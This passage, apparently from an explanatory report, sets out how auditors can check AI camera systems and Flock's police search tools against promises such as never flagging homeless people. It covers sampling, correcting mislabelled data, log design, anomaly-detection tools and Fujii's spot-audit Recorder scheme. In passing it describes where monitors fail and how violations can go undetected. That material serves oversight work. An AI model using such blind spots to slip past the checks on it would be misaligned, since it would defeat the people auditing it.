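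Showing that the operator kept the promise takes far more work. Suppose a sample of 300 alerts contains no violations. If the true violation share were 1%, a sample of that size would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so 30 alerts without a violation would only put the share below about 10%.

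Because 300 is a large share of the year's 1,000 alerts, an exact calculation sets the limit slightly lower, at eight violations. A sample can support a promise of "fewer than 1 alert in 100", but to support a promise of "never", she would have to establish the status of all 1,000 people without a mistake.

These figures assume that every alert had the same chance of selection. If a guard chooses the cases, or the auditor works only on weekday afternoons, she learns only about the cases she reviews, not about the whole year.

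When a restriction concerns purpose, a case file can replace the interview. An auditor of police searches could draw 300 log entries at random and ask the department behind each one for the case file. With the case codes that Flock plans to require by the end of 2026, she should at least know which file to request. If the file mentions the plate, the search probably served the case, though the officer may also have had a private reason. Anonymous chatbot users leave no case file, and an auditor often can't contact them either.

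### Finding out who is homeless

Even an interviewer needs careful questions, because people sleep in cars, on friends' sofas and in motels. Bratcher, Waddell and colleagues (2025), in *Field Testing and Validation of a New Question Set*, tested a set that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helped develop. The interviewer asks where the person stayed, whether it was one place or several, and whether the arrangement is short-term. The questions should take less than two minutes and can cover any period, so an auditor could ask about the night of the alert.

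Interviewers asked 481 people the questions at food pantries and public clinics in Fulton County, Georgia. Of these, 139 reported being homeless at some point in the previous two weeks, and nobody declined to answer the housing questions. The answers did not settle the status of 11 people. Respondents were probably more willing to talk because they had chosen to visit the clinic or pantry and received a $10 gift card, so a man whom a guard has just woken may be less willing.

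Checking records doesn't require interviewing people, but it misses most of those who are homeless. Bratcher and colleagues also searched the local database of homelessness services and found usable records for 26 respondents. The records matched the answers of 24, which is good evidence that the questions get accurate answers. But they confirmed that only 18 of the 139 people who reported being homeless were.

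Health records also miss many people without stable housing. A Canadian study, *Characteristics of Adults With Addictions and Mental Health Problems*, used a definition of homelessness that identifies an estimated 19% to 36% of homeless people and almost never mislabels someone who has a home. In *Assessing longitudinal housing status using Electronic Health Record data*, software that searched doctors' notes detected unstable housing in about 20% of the relevant visits, and diagnosis codes detected it in about 10%. Only 12 patients in that comparison had been unstably housed, so the percentages are rough.

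### Correcting for wrong labels

An auditor can correct for errors like these if she knows how common they are. Sensitivity is the share of homeless people whom her labels mark as homeless. Specificity is the share of housed people whom they mark as housed. If *v* is the true violation share and *m* is the share she measures, then

*m* = sensitivity × *v* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *v*).

The two terms are the homeless people she labels correctly and the housed people she labels wrongly. Solving for *v* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

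*v* = (*m* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose her labels mark 60 of 300 sampled sleepers as homeless, or 20%, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected share is 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%, which is about 43 people. As a check, the labels would correctly mark 34 of those 43 and wrongly mark 26 of the other 257, for a total of 60.

The correction removes the bias but widens the margin of error. If the auditor knew the sensitivity and specificity of her labels exactly, the 95% interval in this example would run from about 8% to 21%. If she had estimated them by checking her labels on only 50 homeless and 50 housed people, it would run from about 2% to 27%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a study of pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive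 for 12 of 225 participants, or 5.3%, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the test's validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

The error rates also have to come from people like those in the audit, because questions that work well in a clinic may work badly in a doorway at night.

Poor sensitivity is particularly misleading when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose she checks 300 alerts against records that identify only 19% to 36% of homeless people, and no name matches. The true violation share could still be as high as 3% to 5%, several times the upper limit that complete records would give. *Catching One in Five* (2026) similarly concludes that when a language model checking AI agents' work misses most defects, a measured defect rate near zero is almost no evidence about the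 true rate.

The auditor also cannot rely on hired people to label the footage, because the formula needs labelers who do clearly better than chance. When all the clips look alike, a labeler who marks 40% of them "homeless" will mark about 40% of the homeless people and about 40% of the others. Sensitivity is then 0.4 and specificity 0.6, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. If labelers do slightly better than chance, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to 1.05, an error of one point in the measured share still moves the corrected share by 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability when language models do the labeling.

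### The people an audit misses

Some sleepers will leave before the interviewer arrives, and some will refuse to talk. Suppose she reaches 200 of the 300 people in her sample, and 40 of those 200 are homeless. That is 20% of the people she interviewed, but the figure for the whole sample could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the missing 100 were homeless, to 47%, if all of them were.

The auditor can narrow that range only by making assumptions about who is missing. In the HIV study, 19 of the 244 participants had refused the test. Edwards and colleagues gave extra weight to tested participants who resembled those 19 in age, education and other recorded characteristics, which barely changed the result. This works if those characteristics explain who refuses. In the doorway case, the missing people might be residents whose locksmith has arrived, or homeless people who leave when they see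 someone with a clipboard. The auditor should therefore publish the 13% and the 47% beside her estimate.

An auditor also needs data on people the system did not flag. She can measure the 30% violation share from a sample of alerts alone, but she cannot learn how many permitted flags the system gives up, or that the two-minute rule flags visits by homeless people about 28 times as often as other visits.

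Unflagged homeless people are harder to find by chance. They account for 1,200 of the year's 99,000 visits without an alert, so a random sample of 300 would include about four of their visits. She can sample night visits more heavily, since more homeless people are likely to be there then, and give each one less weight in the totals.

If the camera system picks the people to interview, it raises an alert about each one, so the audit violates the commitment it is meant to test. An interviewer can instead stand at the door during randomly chosen hours, speak to everyone who stops, and then compare her notes with the alert log.

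### What area totals can reveal

An operator may want to avoid interviews and use existing totals. Suppose its log shows that the system flagged 5% of the people who passed a busier building, and a city survey shows that 8% of those passers-by were homeless. Out of 1,000 passers-by, the system flagged 50, and 80 were homeless. All, some, or none of the 50 could be among the 80. Anywhere from 0 to 5% of passers-by could therefore be both flagged and homeless, and the violation share among flagged people could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

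Under the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, the overlap between two groups is at most the size of the smaller group and at least the amount by which their combined size exceeds the whole population. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, apply these bounds to audits in which one dataset contains the decisions and another contains people's group membership. They prove that the gap between groups generally cannot be determined from two such datasets, however large. Any single number an auditor reports then depends on an assumption she cannot test.

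The range shrinks if both datasets share a detail that helps to predict who is flagged or who is homeless. Suppose both record the time of day:

| | Passers-by | Flagged | Homeless | Lowest possible overlap | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 44 | 76 | 20 | 44 |
| Day | 900 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 48 |

At night, 100 people passed, of whom 44 were flagged and 76 were homeless. Those two groups add up to 120, so at least 20 people must belong to both. The auditor has shown that at least 20 of the 44 flags, more than 40%, were violations, without learning any particular person's housing status. On the outcome reading, that is enough to show the operator broke its promise.

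The shared detail determines how far the range shrinks. Kallus and colleagues used location and income as proxies for race in mortgage data, and the ranges stayed wide. In a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data gave much narrower ranges. The totals must also describe the same people, so an auditor can learn little from a January homeless count about who passed the cameras in July.

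Linking the datasets person by person narrows the range further. If the auditor could establish that 25 of the 50 flagged people were homeless and 15 were not, only 10 would remain uncertain, and the overlap would be between 25 and 35 people. But she would need names or faces to make the links, and the point of using totals was to avoid collecting them.

### When the auditor guesses

An operator might try to fill the gap by estimating from the footage who is homeless. Lenders and their regulators have long experience with this kind of estimation, because American credit-card and car-loan companies generally may not require applicants to state their race. Regulators have estimated race from surnames and addresses, including in a $98 million case against a car lender.

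*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how such estimates can mislead. In its example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighborhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. The neighborhoods are the same size, so the lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighborhood would report a gap of 100 points.

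In the doorway example, the same method can miss violations. Suppose the operator suppresses every alert about a person with a backpack, and the auditor labels people as homeless if they have one. She would find no violations among the remaining 620 alerts, although 60 of them concern homeless people. She would miss those 60 because her labels rely on the same cue the system used to make its decisions.

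Chen and colleagues suggest using probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Each of the 620 people without a backpack has a 9.7% chance of being homeless, and adding up those chances gives the correct total of 60. But the method is accurate only if, among people with the same cues, alerts are unrelated to housing status. If homeless people without backpacks lie in the doorway longer and trigger more alerts than housed people without backpacks, the auditor will count too few violations.

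Later research extends these methods to more incomplete data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) computes ranges for fairness measures from separate datasets that overlap only partly. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares audits in which labels are missing at random with audits in which some people are more likely to lack them. It argues that a report should disclose enough about the gaps for readers to tell real harm from noise. For the doorway, the report would give the number of sampled people whose housing status is unknown, broken down by hour.

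### Changing one cue

Under the process reading, the auditor needs to find out what the system responds to, and she can do that with paired tests, without knowing where anyone lives. She takes a clip of a sleeper, makes a copy that differs only in whether there is a backpack, runs both through the system and compares the alerts.

Suppose she does this with 200 clips. In 170 pairs, the backpack makes no difference. In 26 pairs the system flags only the version with the backpack, and in 4 it flags only the version without. If the backpack had no effect, the 30 pairs with differing results should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 26 to 4 would occur less than once in 10,000 times. She can conclude that the backpack makes an alert more likely.

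Proxy use requires both influence and association, and this establishes only influence. To establish association, she still needs outside data showing that homeless sleepers carry backpacks more often than others do. A survey from another part of the city might be enough.

Paired tests cannot measure violations, because the people in the test footage have no relevant housing status. They may be actors, or the same man with and without a backpack edited in. The two-minute rule would pass the backpack test perfectly and still flag 300 homeless people a year. A system that suppresses alerts about people with backpacks would fail the test but commit only 60 violations. A good result from paired tests therefore does not support an operator's public claim that it "never flags homeless people."

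A test that finds no change is limited evidence even about how the system makes decisions. The auditor tests only the cues she thinks of, and the system may respond to a combination, such as a backpack with worn shoes. If 300 pairs show no change, she can say only that the cue changes fewer than about 1% of decisions on similar footage. The software may also respond to traces left by editing, so it is safer to film an actor twice, with and without the cue, or to test an edit that should make no difference, such as adding a poster to the wall.

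The same design works for a chatbot. An auditor can ask it how to open a lock, varying the dialect or the stated reason, and compare the answers. This would show whether the chatbot treats dialect as evidence of bad intent, but not how many burglars it has helped.

Finally, the auditor has to ask why the operator chose the rule, since the motive can make a neutral rule a stand-in for a prohibited one. Dated design notes and emails might reveal the motive, if the operator kept them, but footage will not.

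### What the logs must contain

All of these audits depend on records that the operator must start keeping before anyone asks for them:

| Record | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| Every alert, with its time, camera, rule and recipient | Draw a random sample |
| Alerts that the system suppressed, and a random sample of visits without alerts | Estimate lost permitted flags and compare rates |
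| The score, the threshold and the software version | Repeat the decision and run paired tests on the same version |
| What the guard did after the alert | Count wakings and calls to the police |
| Every search, including blocked ones, with the user, wording, stated reason, case number and cameras searched | Compare the reason with the case file and test the filter |
| Every change of settings, with its author and date | Check the capability reading |
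| Every time someone opens, exports or deletes a record | Detect tampering |

A case from Mountain View, California, shows why an audit should cover system settings. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), the city's police found that Flock had switched on nationwide access to their data without telling them. A statewide search setting had also been active on 29 of 30 cameras since their installation, and more than 250 California agencies had used it to make about 600,000 unauthorized searches in just over a year. The police chief shut down all the cameras in February 2026, and the city council voted to end the contract. An auditor who read only the city's written policy would have found nothing wrong, but a dated record of each setting, sent automatically to someone at the city, could have revealed the problem on the first day.

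### Does Flock log a blocked search?

Two of Flock Safety's public statements would lead an auditor to expect different things in its logs. In its article on search filters, which block searches made for reasons related to immigration or reproductive care, Flock says the platform "doesn't process, store, or log any prohibited queries". Five months later, Thomas wrote that "every search in the Flock system is permanently logged and auditable".

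Whether these statements conflict depends on what counts as a search. If the filter stops a query before it runs, Flock could argue that no search took place and there was nothing to log. In a letter to California police agencies, *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Colwell writes that the software does not query the agency's data when an officer uses a blocked keyword, which supports this interpretation.

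However, this interpretation does not fit everything Flock has said. Flock says the filter excludes only camera networks that have it switched on, so a search for a prohibited reason could still run on the others. Flock would then have to log a prohibited query or leave a completed search out of its log, and either would contradict one of the statements.

Flock also logs at least some blocked queries in FreeForm, its tool for searching footage by description. Thomas writes that the test logs from Dunwoody, Georgia, show the blocked search for "Star of David". Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* lists a "Moderation" field in the log agencies can download of their own searches. Flock may treat the two filters differently. An auditor could settle this in a few minutes by entering a prohibited reason in each tool and checking whether the log shows it.

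If Flock does not log blocked reasons, an auditor loses some of her best evidence. Suppose an officer types "immigration", finds that the Illinois cameras are missing from the results, and tries again with "investigation". The two entries together would strongly suggest a false reason, but the second alone would look like millions of other searches. The auditor also could not check whether the filter blocks legitimate searches by mistake. Privacy is an argument for discarding blocked queries, since they may contain sensitive details about a patient or an immigrant. The operator could instead keep only the time, the user and the category that triggered the block.

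A permanent log helps only people who can read it. Flock removed the typed reason, the officer's name and the plate from the records that a camera's owner receives about other agencies' searches, according to a company email in van Pelt's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (2025). Without those details, a town could not notice that one officer elsewhere had searched its cameras for the same plate 180 times.

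The log can also last longer than the evidence. In August 2026, Flock shortened its default retention period for plate data from 30 days to seven. This is good for drivers' privacy, but an auditor who arrives two months after a search may find its log entry and none of the pictures it returned.

### Looking for unusual searches

Nobody can read every entry in a large log, so in April 2026 Flock released Audit Assistance, software that helps its customers find suspicious searches. It monitors searches continuously and reports patterns outside an agency's typical use, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). Examples include repeated searches for one plate and bursts of searches in the middle of the night, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*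 (2026).

About a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers had adopted the tool voluntarily by August. Langley announced that all 7,000 must use it by the end of the year, and that the software will lock out users whose activity meets its criteria until an administrator has reviewed that activity.

Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees, four of them officers, who were accused of misuse that included searching for friends and family. The department said it learned of the misuse through Flock's voluntary audit function (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). This kind of audit is well suited to detecting stalking, which often involves searching for the same plate repeatedly.

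Other violations look ordinary. If a department regularly searches for homeless people under "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations", one more search matches its typical use. The software compares officers with their own department, so it is least likely to detect improper searches where they are most common. An officer who searches once for a former partner may not stand out either.

It is also unclear how much misuse the tool misses. The ACLU of South Dakota notes that nobody has evaluated it independently. Flock keeps its criteria secret so that officers cannot evade them, which is a reasonable concern, but the company could let an outside evaluator test the software under a confidentiality agreement. The Savannah case shows that the tool can find misuse, but not what share it finds. To estimate that share, an auditor would have to compare a random sample of the searches the tool did not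 report with case files.

The reports go to an administrator at the same agency, and in some towns the administrator is the police chief. In Georgia, authorities charged a chief with stalking after he searched for his former girlfriend's plate hundreds of times. If he had been the administrator, the alert would have gone to him. Langley told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that he hoped mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or outside supervision. Sending a copy of each report to someone outside the police department would be more reliable than depending on those officials to act.

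### Spot audits

*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, called the Verifiable Record of AI Output. Each city would run its AI cameras behind a firewall controlled by an independent organization called the Recorder. Before any result leaves the camera system, the operator would declare which cameras and hours it covers and what it is for. The Recorder would check the declaration against rules set by law and enter its decision in a record that is hard to alter.

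The Recorder cannot see the footage, so it can check only whether the declared purpose is allowed. An operator could say it needs footage to find a missing child, then use it for something else. To catch such lies, auditors would make unannounced checks, comparing a declaration with what the system released. An earlier paper on the same framework, *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025), has the Recorder choose outputs at random and require the operator to hand over the means of decrypting them. The paper also adds heavy penalties for false declarations and rewards for whistleblowers.

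Fujii proposes that the expected penalty for misuse should be greater than its expected benefit, but does not set a fixed number of audits. If auditors inspect a share *a* of outputs and recognize a misuse with probability *d*, the penalty must be greater than the benefit divided by *a* × *d*. For example, if they inspect one output in 100 and recognize half of the misuses they inspect, the penalty must be more than 200 times the benefit. More frequent audits permit smaller penalties, but they expose more private footage to auditors.

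Random checks of this kind would work well for restrictions whose violations auditors can see in the output. If an operator declares "loitering alert" and the clip shows a woman walking past, the declaration was false. The checks would work much less well when the deciding fact is hidden. The clip of the homeless man matches the declaration "person lying down for two minutes" as well as the clip of the resident does. Footage of a street where a child went missing may also show a former partner's front door, so the released file could fit both the declared purpose and the real one. To catch that lie, auditors would have to find out who received the footage and what that person did next.

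Fujii's scheme has other gaps, some of which he acknowledges. Output that bypasses the firewall leaves no record. The operators could gain influence over the Recorder. If a city adopts discriminatory rules, the system may enforce them faithfully. No existing institution does the Recorder's job, and Fujii suggests giving it to a court or a body between the courts and the administration.

### Who should hold the answers

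An outcome audit requires someone to collect the information that the promise was supposed to keep away from the system. A list of 300 people with their housing status and the nights they slept in a doorway would be useful to police, landlords and immigration agents. Matching people with a homelessness database is even more intrusive. To do it, Bratcher and colleagues needed full names and birth dates, which a camera operator has no other reason to collect.

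It is probably safest if the operator never sees individual answers. It can give an outreach group the time and reference number of each sampled alert, and the group can report back only totals. American lending rules offer a precedent for limiting how such answers are used. Chen and colleagues note that lenders may ask applicants to volunteer their race, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance and will not affect the loan. A sleeper should receive the same assurance, and he is more likely to believe it from an outreach worker than from the company whose guard woke him.

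Reporting only totals does not always protect people's privacy. If the group reports that it sampled one alert on Monday and found one violation, the operator learns that the man in that alert was homeless. Reporting once a year avoids most of these disclosures.

The interviewer can even avoid learning whether a particular sleeper is homeless. She gives him a die to roll in private. If it shows a one, he says "homeless"; if it shows a two, he says "housed"; otherwise he tells the truth. No single answer proves whether he is homeless, but the method's sensitivity and specificity are both known to be exactly 5/6. If 30% of the sleepers are homeless, about 36.7% will say so, and the Rogan-Gladen formula converts that figure back to 30%. She needs about two and a half times as many interviews to get the same precision as truthful direct answers would give. Because the method cannot confirm any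 single violation, it suits a promise about the share of violations better than a promise that there will never be one.

On the process reading, collecting housing status for an audit does not break the promise as long as the answers never reach the system or the people who adjust it. An engineer who received the answers could use them to train a detector of housing status, so the outreach group should delete the individual answers once it has checked its totals.

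### A minimal plan for the doorway

The operator of the apartment building could run the following audit with one part-time interviewer and an outside auditor:

1. **Publish the test.** Before collecting any data, state which reading of the promise applies, what counts as homeless, and what result would count as failure.
2. **Keep the records.** Log every alert, suppressed alert, guard response and change of settings, and send the auditor a copy that the operator cannot edit.
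3. **Sample the alerts.** Have the software choose three in every ten alerts at random, about six a week, after it has sent them to the guard. The interviewer then visits those sleepers, asks where they have been staying, and records refusals and people she cannot find.
4. **Sample everyone else.** Have her spend some randomly chosen hours at the door, more of them at night, and speak to everyone who stops there.
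5. **Test the cues.** After each software update, film actors with and without backpacks, bedding and worn shoes, and compare the alerts.
6. **Report the uncertainty.** Publish the measured violation share, the share corrected for labeling errors, the 95% interval, and the lowest and highest figures that the missing people would allow.
7. **Separate the data.** Let the outreach group hold the individual answers, give the auditor only totals, and delete the answers after the annual report.

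If the system still uses the two-minute rule, the interviewer will very probably meet a homeless person among the first ten sleepers she reaches. Under the outcome reading of the promise, the operator can then stop the audit and change the system or the promise before paying for the other 290 interviews.
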